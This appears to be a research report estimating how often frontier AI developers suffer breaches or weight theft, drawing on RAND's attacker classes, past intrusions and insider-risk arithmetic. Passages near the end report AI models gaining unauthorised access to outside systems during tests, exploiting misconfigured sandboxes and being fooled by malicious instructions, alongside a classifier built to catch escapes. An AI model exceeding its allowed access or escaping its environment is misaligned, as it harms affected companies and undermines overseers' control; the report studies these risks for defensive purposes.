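The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, shows that an average rate can understate the risk to valuable targets. Russian intelligence hackers hid a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network software, and 18,000 organisations installed it. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the hackers then chose just over 200 of these to exploit, including Microsoft, Cisco and several American government departments. The hackers controlled each intrusion by hand and went unnoticed for about 14 months. They chose only about 1% of the customers with the back door, but a customer with valuable secrets was much more likely to be chosen.

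### RAND's five classes of attacker

Developers and their critics now describe attackers using terms from RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. The study sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a corresponding security level for each.

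| Class | Most that one operation can use | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 |
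| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so the same country can run operations in more than one class. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The risk to a developer therefore depends partly on how much a state wants that developer's model.

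At SL2, a company keeps the weights only on servers and requires staff to use hardware keys to reach them. SL3 adds approval by several people and software that lets researchers work with the weights but makes them hard to copy. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

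### What the experts' scores mean

RAND lists 38 attack methods, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It included most of them because it found evidence that someone had used them. It added a few that most experts expected to see soon, or that several experts knew of from undisclosed cases.

The experts then judged how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. RAND published the results as scores from 1 to 5, which correspond to ranges of probability:

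| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Using a misconfiguration | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Drawing on a stock of zero-days | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists.

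Exploiting exposed credentials takes little skill. Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of some success, and a state's chance is at most two and a half times as high. States have no advantage over criminal gangs in exploiting misconfigurations, presumably because success depends mainly on whether the company has made a mistake.

A stock of zero-days separates states from everyone else. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. Nevo said a capable attacker can also break into the systems researchers use to report flaws to software makers, and learn of each flaw before a patch exists. Nevo thought machine-learning software was especially vulnerable because companies had built it in a hurry, on top of large amounts of other people's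 code.

These percentages describe a single operation, so they can't be read as a developer's yearly risk, which also depends on how many operations the developer faces in a year. RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company with SL1 security and that the attacker is the most capable in its class. It counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain.

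The scores for states are also the least certain. RAND calls them a "center of mass" of expert opinion, since some experts gave only ranges or comments. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and a stock of zero-days was one of the methods they disagreed about most. RAND thinks the scores may be too low, partly because experts can't assess methods that states have kept secret.

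### Well-defended targets that lost secrets

Another way to estimate the risk is to look at organisations that, like frontier developers, had both strong defences and something that capable attackers wanted. RAND names Google, Microsoft and American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. These are some of the best-known cases:

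| Date | Target | Attacker | Way in | What the attacker got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Google | Hackers in China | Zero-day in a web browser | Intellectual property |
| 2011 | RSA, a maker of login tokens | China, according to American officials | Infected email attachment | Secrets behind the tokens |
| By 2016 | NSA, the American signals intelligence agency | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Hacking tools |
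| 2019–2020 | Microsoft and others | Russian intelligence | SolarWinds update | Some of Microsoft's source code, among much else |
| 2022 | Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft | Lapsus$, a gang that included teenagers | Mostly stolen credentials and deceived staff | Source code |
| 2023 | Microsoft | Hackers in China | Stolen signing key | Email of senior American officials |
| 2023–2024 | Microsoft | Russian intelligence | Guessed password | Executives' email and some source code |

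The signing key is probably the closest parallel to model weights, because it was also a file that was valuable to anyone who could copy it. Microsoft used it to prove that a login was genuine, so anyone with a copy could forge logins to customers' email. A US government review board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

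Capable attackers can sometimes succeed with simple methods. In the most recent case, Russian hackers guessed the password to an old test account that had no multi-factor authentication, then used its permissions to reach senior staff's email. Fixing ordinary security mistakes therefore makes a frontier developer harder for both states and criminals to breach, though it won't stop an attacker with a stock of zero-days.

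Lapsus$, a gang with modest technical skills, stole source code from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft within a few weeks, even though all three had large security teams. An estimate that considers only state attackers would miss groups like this.

The RSA and NSA cases also show that stolen secrets can be used against other organisations. Hackers used what they had stolen from RSA to attack the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. After someone published the NSA's tools, North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

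### A list of successes isn't a rate

These cases show that strong defences can fail, but not how often, because the list includes only successful attacks. Seven successes would mean a 50% success rate if there were 14 attempts, but only 0.1% if there were 7,000. The number of attempts is hard to estimate because companies rarely announce failed attacks, and many go unnoticed.

One exception is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, and succeeded in "a small number of cases". If that means two to four, the success rate was 7% to 13%. However, the group was attacking many organisations at once and would presumably put more effort into a single target it badly wanted.

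A better approach is to choose the organisations before counting the breaches. For example, Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would appear on almost any list of large, well-defended technology companies. Together they provide 80 company-years of data from 2009 to 2024. The table includes five intrusions at these companies, or 0.06 per company per year (95% interval 0.02 to 0.15).

This rate is a minimum, because the table includes only famous cases and omits any that stayed secret. Four of the five intrusions happened at Microsoft. Without Microsoft, the rate would be one intrusion in 64 company-years, or about 0.016. Microsoft runs email and login systems for governments, which may attract more spies than phones or online shopping do. It may also have had weaker security. A frontier developer could attract as many spies as Microsoft does without having weaker security.

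### How secure are developers in 2026?

The most detailed public information comes from Anthropic. Its ASL-3 security standard, in force since May 2025, is meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack with new chains of zero-days. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, reports Anthropic's admission that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet protect against these insiders and states.

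Anthropic's standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the change log of its safety policy, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, including senior researchers, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard without reaching SL3.

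Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, and a rule that only approved programs can run. Administrators of its cloud systems have to log in again every hour. According to the commentary, Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version. The commentary doesn't identify which six. Withholding the caveats may be sensible, because a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but outsiders then can't tell whether the most important controls are complete.

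Other developers publish less. OpenAI's framework requires extra security for models with "Critical" capabilities, even during development, but *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, finds the details of those measures vague or missing. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 on RAND's scale, depending on which capability thresholds a model reaches. These recommendations don't show how secure the company is today.

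Outside specialists put the leading developers' security at or near SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes it as broadly equivalent to SL3, with a few measures from SL4. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave, as SL4 requires, but does so through its network rather than dedicated hardware.

A year earlier, Thiergart (2025) gave a lower estimate in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights. She helps to lead a group of about 40 people who want to make SL5 possible for American AI companies. She thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were far behind. The difference could reflect a year of progress, but both estimates are informed opinions, and Thiergart pointed out that no company states its level publicly.

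Recent intrusions suggest that SL3 is too high a rating for some parts of these companies. Hacktron's attack on OpenAI's internal code took under three days and less than $3,000 of AI use. That fits RAND's budget for an OC2 operation, which SL2 should usually stop. The attack doesn't show how well OpenAI protects its weights, which it keeps elsewhere. But RAND's requirements for each level also cover staff accounts, office networks and suppliers, so a developer with excellent protection for its weights and ordinary protection elsewhere would fall short of SL3. An intruder could also use the weaker systems to study the stronger ones.

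Suppliers are a similar weak point. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key, which let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and stopped them within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The incident may be the Mythos case that Bloomberg reported in April, though the details differ.

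### What AI adds to the number of attacks

RAND defined its classes in 2024, when an attack's strength depended mainly on the number and skill of the people behind it. AI tools can now do some of those people's work, so $10,000 buys a more capable attack than it did then.

Anthropic's September report (2026) covers people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says AI helps at every stage of an attack, so attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. It considers this a bigger problem than AI that writes new exploits in large numbers, which commentators often worry about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the report links cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Fortune (2026) warns that people without much technical skill can now attack thousands of systems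 at once.

Defenders also have less time to respond. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between a vulnerability's discovery and a confirmed exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. In Verizon's data, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch every affected machine against a vulnerability that attackers were known to be exploiting. A company that patched several times faster would still be exposed for days.

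In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards, which most criminals can't switch off so easily. But a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, and so could anyone with a sufficiently capable open model.

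None of this evidence gives a yearly count of attacks on frontier developers, so the effect on their risk is unknown. Risk can grow more slowly than the number of attacks. Suppose a developer has an exploitable weakness in one year out of ten, and each attempt in such a year has a 10% chance of finding it. With ten attempts a year, the yearly chance of an intrusion is 6.5%. With 100 attempts, it is 10%, and further attempts add almost nothing because the developer has no such weakness in the other nine years.

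AI that discovers new flaws is more dangerous than AI that repeats known attacks, because it increases the number of years in which attackers can find a flaw to exploit. Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first, which is why Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Whether this lowers the risk depends on how quickly companies install the fixes.

### Reasons for a smaller adjustment

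A rival may have easier ways to get a model's capabilities than stealing its weights. It can imitate the model through distillation, which Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing. It can also steal the methods used to build the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A useful method may be short enough to explain in a conversation, so a spy who learns one doesn't have to move terabytes of data past a company's monitoring.

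This is a good argument for lowering the estimate today, but it may weaken over time. Anthropic expects thieves to become more interested in weights as it checks customers more carefully and makes its models harder to imitate, since both measures close off alternatives to theft.

Open models also reduce the value of stolen weights. If anyone can download a similar model within a few months, a thief gains only a few months' lead, though a state might value that lead very highly for cyber operations. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report treats GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, as already equal to Mythos 5. That claim looks too strong, because GLM 5.3 scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability in September 2026, against 58 for the leading closed model.

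Thiergart raises a different objection. She expects both sides to have a stronger reason to sabotage each other's models if Chinese developers catch up with American ones. Fewer attackers would then want to copy the weights, but the number of intrusions might not fall.

States also have to consider the consequences of being caught. In September 2015, China and the United States agreed not to hack each other's companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups fell sharply between 2014 and 2016. This suggests that political pressure can reduce hacking, but the fall began about a year before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The threat of exposure also deters states less when they expect to remain unidentified.

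Even the largest intelligence agencies can't attack everyone, but this limit does little to protect frontier developers, because there are so few of them and their models are so valuable. RAND cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The agencies had thousands of governments, armies and companies to choose from, so most would never be attacked.

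A stronger point is that frontier developers have better defences than the average company in RAND's scoring. Cathedral, for example, couldn't break into Anthropic's own software. But it got in through suppliers' products, and good defences in one place lower the risk only if the attacker has no easier way in.

### How large should the adjustment be?

People who disagree about the adjustment may be thinking of different rates. Capable attackers mainly increase espionage, which is a small part of all breaches at most companies. If e is the share of breaches due to espionage at ordinary companies, and k is how many times as common espionage is at a frontier developer, the total breach rate changes by a factor of

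m = 1 − e + ek

The formula assumes that all other breaches are equally common at both. In Verizon's data, espionage was a motive in 16% of breaches in the Information sector and 3% of those in North America.

| Espionage compared with ordinary companies (k) | All breaches, if e is 3% | All breaches, if e is 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
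| 30 times | 1.9 times | 5.6 times |

If espionage is ten times as common at frontier developers, their risk could correctly be described as ten times normal, counting only espionage, or about twice normal, counting all breaches. The espionage rate matters more for model weights, though criminals and insiders might take them too. Nobody has measured the espionage multiplier, k, so a value of ten is a judgement, though it seems plausible for a company that several states would like to steal from.

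The public record provides a rough check. In the British government's survey, 3% of large businesses said that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to their files or networks in the past year. The rate for the five large technology companies was about twice that, at 0.06 a year. Among frontier developers, uninvited outsiders got in twice in 22 developer-years, or 0.09 a year, which is about three times the survey rate.

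Each of the three figures rests on two to five cases, so chance alone could explain the differences. The survey includes incidents that never became public and the other two figures don't, so the real gap is probably larger than the measured one. Journalists and researchers watch AI companies unusually closely, which inflates the measured gap, but this seems unlikely to outweigh the intrusions that states have kept secret.

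The multiplier should apply only to rates from ordinary companies. The 0.09 rate comes from frontier developers, so it already reflects how much attackers want their models. Multiplying it by three or ten would count that interest twice. The rate still needs a correction for undetected or undisclosed intrusions, and another if attackers are more interested or better equipped than they were in 2023.

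## How do staff numbers, access and security teams change the rate?

If each person with access to model weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of stealing or losing them, a developer that gives access to 1,000 people has a 9.5% chance of a loss each year, and one that gives access to 50 people has a 0.5% chance. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, but rough comparisons with other groups suggest it is reasonable, if slightly high. The effect of hiring more security staff is much harder to establish, because attackers tend to target the companies that hire the most.

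### The arithmetic of access

If p is each person's yearly chance of causing a loss and n is the number of people with access, the chance of at least one loss is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance per person | 50 people | 200 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 18% | 63% | 99% |

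When the total risk is small, it is close to n × p. Halving the number of people with access (n), which a company can do in an afternoon, therefore reduces the total risk about as much as halving the risk from each person (p).

The hard part of counting people with access is deciding whom to include. Some people can run a program that reads the weights, some can copy them to another machine, and some can change who is allowed to do either. A company that counts only the people on its official access list will miss the administrators who can add themselves to it. It may also miss staff at the cloud companies that host its models, and outsiders can't tell whether there are tens or hundreds of these staff.

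The rate also depends on how long people have access. In 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with "standing access" (permission that never lapses) to systems that hold weights or customer data. If an engineer needs the weights for 20 hours a year and has permission only for those hours, a thief who steals the engineer's login at a random moment has about a 0.2% chance of getting it while it gives access to the weights. Time limits do little to stop an engineer who wants to steal the weights and can wait for the next approved session.

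### When people's risks are linked

The formula treats each person's risk as independent, but some causes affect everyone at once. Suppose everyone with access uses the same remote-login tool, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it lets an intruder act as any of them. If each person also adds an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the total risk is 10.4% with 1,000 people and 1.5% with 50. Cutting the number of people to a twentieth reduces the risk only sevenfold, because the tool's 1% risk stays the same however few people use it.

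A manager can have a similar effect by telling a team to skip a slow security step, which makes the whole team careless on the same day.

The formula also fails, for a different reason, when a foreign state recruits insiders, because the state needs only one recruit. If it approaches 30 people and each has a 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 26%. That figure is the same whether the company gives access to 50 people or 1,000, as long as the state can identify 30 of them. A short list still helps because the names are harder to discover and it is practical to brief everyone on the list. Each approach also gives the company a chance to hear about the attempt.

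Risk also varies between people. Verizon reports that contributors who monitor staff behaviour have long found that a small group of employees commits most policy violations. Suppose ten people out of 1,000 each have a 1 in 200 chance of causing a loss, and the other 990 each have a 1 in 20,000 chance. The total risk is again about 9.5%. If the company cuts access to 50 people but keeps those ten, the risk falls only to 5.1%. This could easily happen if the riskiest people are senior researchers whom the company doesn't want to inconvenience.

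### Employees who took AI secrets

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, committed the best-documented theft by an employee of a frontier developer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models.

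During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then began setting up another. He told investors he could build his own AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. He moved the files to his personal computer in December 2023, shortly before he left Google.

Ding's job gave him access to this kind of material, so better passwords would not have stopped him. A review of his activity when he resigned might have caught the December download, but he had started copying 19 months earlier. Office records would not have helped much either. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's identification card to make Ding appear to be at work while he was in China promoting his company.

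The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved the required link to a foreign state, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026; The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). The judge wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

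MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the rest of his conviction. For now, his case counts as a theft by an employee for his own benefit. Anyone who used the January verdict to estimate how often states recruit AI engineers would now have to remove it.

Linwei Ding's punishment was light. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of one day less than 12 months, though this was above the standard range of zero to six months. By comparison, the US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files about missile-detection technology. Less than a year in prison may not deter someone who hopes to build a company on the stolen material.

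A second dispute shows why accusations should be counted separately from confirmed thefts. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it poached employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information. The judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 and wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). She allowed xAI to try again, then dismissed the case for good in June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI failed to show that OpenAI had induced Xuechen Li, a former senior xAI engineer, to reveal anything about xAI's Grok chatbot.

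xAI has also sued Li himself. The rulings on OpenAI's conduct don't settle whether Li took anything, so his case remains an allegation.

Lawsuits give a distorted picture of who steals secrets. In 2010, the lawyer David Almeling and colleagues found that the accused was an employee or business partner in more than 85% of American federal trade-secret cases. But a company can only sue someone it has identified and can bring to court, which rules out most foreign hackers.

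### A rate per person

Breach reports leave out the employees who never caused a breach, but three other sources allow a rough rate per person.

In the British government's survey, 6% of large businesses (those with at least 250 employees) reported that their own staff had gained unauthorised access to files or networks in the past year, including by accident. If each affected business had one case, the rate is at most about 1 in 4,000 employees a year, and about 1 in 16,000 if the typical business has 1,000 employees.

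The second is the record of AI companies. My guess is that about 20,000 people at the six frontier developers could see valuable AI secrets in an average year from 2023 to 2026, which makes 80,000 person-years. Ding is the one confirmed thief. If the accusations against Li and the OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 with hiding a recording device are both true, there were three.

The third is espionage by Americans. Katherine Herbig, who studied spies for the US Defense Department, counted 209 Americans involved in espionage and related offences between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Roughly four million Americans hold security clearances, though the number has varied and not all of the 209 had a clearance.

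| Group | What counts | Yearly rate per person |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of large British businesses | Unauthorised access, including by accident | 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 4,000 |
| Technical staff at frontier developers | Known or alleged theft of AI secrets | 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 27,000 |
| Americans with security clearances | Known espionage | About 1 in a million |

The British figure includes many events in which nobody lost anything, while the other two leave out people who were never caught. If only 30% of thefts by employees of AI companies become public, the middle range rises to between 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 8,000, which puts an assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 near the top.

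That range covers theft of any valuable AI secret, and weights are harder to take than documents because two terabytes is thousands of times more data than 2,000 pages. The range doesn't include people who lose the weights by accident, though. The rate for cleared Americans is much lower, partly because the government investigates them before giving them access and partly because most of them know nothing that a foreign state would pay much for.

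A yearly rate also doesn't show when the risk is highest. If employees mostly steal when they leave, and the chance of theft is 1 in 2,000 per departure, a company that loses a fifth of its staff each year has an average rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year. If it lost half its researchers in a year, the rate among them would be two and a half times as high.

### Malice, coercion and carelessness

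Most insiders who cause breaches don't intend any harm. Verizon counted 1,750 breaches from errors and 766 from deliberate misuse of access, and convenience was the motive in 60% of the misuse cases. If that percentage holds for all 766, errors and convenience caused about 2,210 breaches and malice about 310, a ratio of seven to one. The ratio falls to less than four to one without misdelivered letters and emails, which are a poor comparison for losing a two-terabyte file.

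Malicious misuse fell from 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition of Verizon's DBIR to 3% in the 2026 edition, according to the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). The share fell mainly because the total number of breaches more than doubled, while the number involving misuse fell only from about 850 to 766. Some of the change also reflects which organisations sent Verizon data and how well they detect insiders.

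Most insiders involved in breaches are ordinary users, but administrators are overrepresented. Among the insiders whose role Verizon could identify, 75% were ordinary users and 19% were system administrators. If administrators make up 2% of a typical workforce, each is about 11 times as likely as a non-administrator to be involved in a breach. Most of these breaches are mistakes, which administrators have more opportunities to make.

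Coercion is the least understood of the three. The nearest figure comes from NetClean, a security company that supplies data to Verizon. Across almost 270,000 work computers, it found that about 1 in 500 employees had opened highly compromising material, such as extremist or exploitative content. An outsider who learned of this could threaten to expose an employee who didn't cooperate.

The 1 in 500 figure measures how many employees a blackmailer could threaten and doesn't count actual threats. It has no stated period, so it can't be converted to a yearly rate. At 1 in 500, a group of 50 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one such employee, and a group of 1,000 would be expected to include two. People can also be vulnerable because of debts, affairs or relatives abroad, which wouldn't show up on a work computer.

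Carelessness, malice and coercion need different defences. An automatic block on large transfers stops a careless employee and slows a malicious one. Requiring a second person's approval works well against a lone thief, but less well if the same state is threatening both people. Employees under threat need a way to tell the company without being punished, which no technical control provides.

### How many people work in security?

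Frontier developers have grown quickly. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and several thousand by 2026. If the number of people with access to weights grew in proportion, from 200 to 1,000, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per person would mean the total risk rose from 2.0% to 9.5%. But access doesn't have to grow with headcount, since most new employees in sales, product design or customer support don't need access to the weights.

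Developers publish very little about the size of their security teams or how many people can access their weights. Anthropic gave neither number when it described its security work in August 2026.

Comparisons with other industries usually use budgets. A 2025 survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search put security at about 11% of the average company's IT budget. This is hard to apply to an AI company because it is unclear whether the computing power it buys for training should count as IT spending. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on ordinary IT and $10 billion on computing for AI. At 11%, its security budget would be $55 million if only ordinary IT counts and more than $1.1 billion if both count. Neither figure shows whether the company has enough people to protect its weights.

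Anthropic did disclose one large change in staffing. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. This effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

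Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic says it made the move because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because its infrastructure and use of AI agents were growing faster than its defences. Although Anthropic announced the move only on 31 August, it was not a response to the incidents the company had reported in July, in which its models gained access to outside companies' systems.

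The 150 engineers shouldn't count as 150 extra security staff, because the move was temporary and Anthropic doesn't say how many worked on each of the three areas. Still, the move shows that a developer can expand its security work within weeks if it is willing to delay products. The results included blocking all outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default and requiring internal services to prove their identity to each other, both of which keep working after the engineers return to their old jobs.

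### Do larger security teams have fewer incidents?

Companies with larger security teams can have more recorded incidents even if the teams are effective. In this invented example, having a large team halves the number of incidents at any company.

| | Small security team | Large security team |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely attacked companies | 80 companies, 0.10 incidents a year each | 20 companies, 0.05 |
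| Often attacked companies | 20 companies, 0.60 | 80 companies, 0.30 |
| Average incidents | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Average incidents detected | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The companies with large security teams have 25% more incidents on average, because most of them are companies that attackers often target. The last row assumes that small teams detect 40% of incidents and large teams detect 80%. A researcher who had only the detected incidents would find 2.5 times as many at companies with large teams, and might conclude that security staff were useless or harmful.

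Following one company over time removes some of these problems but creates another. Companies often add security staff after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably be better anyway. Anthropic had three of its publicly known failures in March and April 2026 and one more by October. Four events in a year are far too few to tell whether the April effort helped, and the later failure, Cathedral's intrusion, was also serious.

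A fairer test would use measures that don't depend on how many incidents a team notices. A company could plant fake keys in its internal systems each month and record how long its staff take to respond when someone uses one. It could also pay the same outside testers to try to break in before and after the team grows.

Extra staff probably help most with a backlog of known work, such as checking unpatched machines or old permissions by hand. They help less when the difficulty is judgement. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty environments used to train its models, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so some of these environments stayed in use too long. More reviewers using the same criteria wouldn't fix that, and Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

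Security staff can also add to the risk, because many need powerful accounts. If a developer moves 150 engineers into security and gives each administrator permissions, attackers have 150 more administrator accounts to target.

### Contractors

Verizon counts independent contractors as insiders but puts a supplier's employees in a separate category, partners. The 12% of breaches that involved insiders therefore includes those involving a freelance programmer who works inside the company, but not those involving only someone at an outside firm that labels the company's data. A developer that estimates its insider risk from this figure has to add the risk from its suppliers' staff separately.

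According to The Next Web, "a few" data-labelling contractors obtained the Anthropic API key in 2026, though the route they used stayed open for several weeks. Nobody has published how many contractors worked for those suppliers, so we can't calculate a rate per person. If three took part, the rate would be 1% among 300 contractors but 0.01% among 30,000.

Contractors who can use a model only through an API add nothing to n in the access formula. Those who can reach the weights should count at least as much as employees, because the developer often relies on another company to check their backgrounds and may not hear when one leaves.

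### AI agents with credentials

AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks, often need credentials to open files, run code or start other programs. CyberArk, which sells tools for managing credentials, estimated in 2025 that organisations had 82 machine identities for every human one. Most of the machine identities belong to ordinary software and don't give access to anything as valuable as model weights.

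A list of accounts can miss AI agents. If 50 researchers with access each run five agents under their own logins, the company still has 50 accounts, but 300 people and agents can access the weights. Anthropic says its internal use of autonomous agents had reached a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring weren't built for.

Staff also install unapproved AI tools. Verizon found that at the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. Many of these extensions collect the pages a user views, including internal ones. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have over 150 such users, none of whom would be on any list of people who share confidential material.

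The same arithmetic applies to agents, but the number of tasks matters more than the number of accounts. If agents do 100,000 tasks a year near the weights, and each task has a one in a million chance of exposing them, the yearly risk is 9.5%, the same as for 1,000 people at 1 in 10,000 each. Nobody has published an error rate of this kind. Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests of its unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs safely. It did find that models had exploited several badly configured sandboxes, but it didn't say how many tests it had reviewed.

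Failures are even less independent among agents than among people, because agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses. A malicious instruction that deceives one will probably deceive many of the others. Having one such agent approve another's work therefore gives less protection than splitting the task between two people.

One advantage of agents is that a company can watch everything they do and stop them before they act. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model under test tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

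## What yearly probability follows for a frontier developer?

A large frontier developer has roughly a one-in-four chance of a significant public security incident in a year, an estimate based mostly on data. The chance that outsiders steal its weights is about 5% a year under a middle set of assumptions. That estimate is based mostly on judgement, and the evidence is thin enough that the figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 35%.

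### A significant public incident

The calculation starts with the Cyentia Institute's estimate for a typical company and adjusts it for size.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical company's yearly chance of an incident | 9.3% | Cyentia's model of public incidents |
| The same as a rate | 0.098 a year | −ln(1 − 0.093) |
| Multiplier for revenue of $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 | Cyentia's comparison by revenue; assumes the developer is in this band |
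| Developer's rate | 0.244 a year | 0.098 × 2.49 |
| Developer's yearly chance | 22% | 1 − exp(−0.244) |

The 22% estimate applies Cyentia's multiplier to a rate, although the multipliers compare probabilities. Multiplying the probability directly gives 23%. The assumption that the 9.3% describes a company with a multiplier of 1 matters more. If it describes a smaller company, as seems likely, the answer could be as high as 35%. Google and Meta are in the band above $100 billion, where the multiplier is 3.46 and the estimate rises from 22% to 29%.

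Multiplying again by 1.55, Cyentia's figure for the Information sector, would give 31% but may count company size twice. Suppose large companies have a 20% chance of an incident and small ones 5%, whatever their sector. If 5% of all companies are large but 25% of information companies are, the average chance is 5.75% for all companies and 8.75% for information companies. The sector appears to raise the risk by about half, although it has no effect. Multiplying the overall average by the size and sector factors would give a large information company a 30% chance instead of the true 20%.

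Cyentia's other sector figure, 8.4%, is slightly below the typical company's, so using it would lower the 22% to 20%. Since the two sector figures would move the estimate in opposite directions, it is safer not to adjust for sector.

### Adding the AI companies' own record

The 22% figure leaves out what has happened at AI companies. Bayesian updating can combine that record with the figure. It starts with a prior, a spread of plausible rates before the new data, and gives more weight to the rates that make the new data likely.

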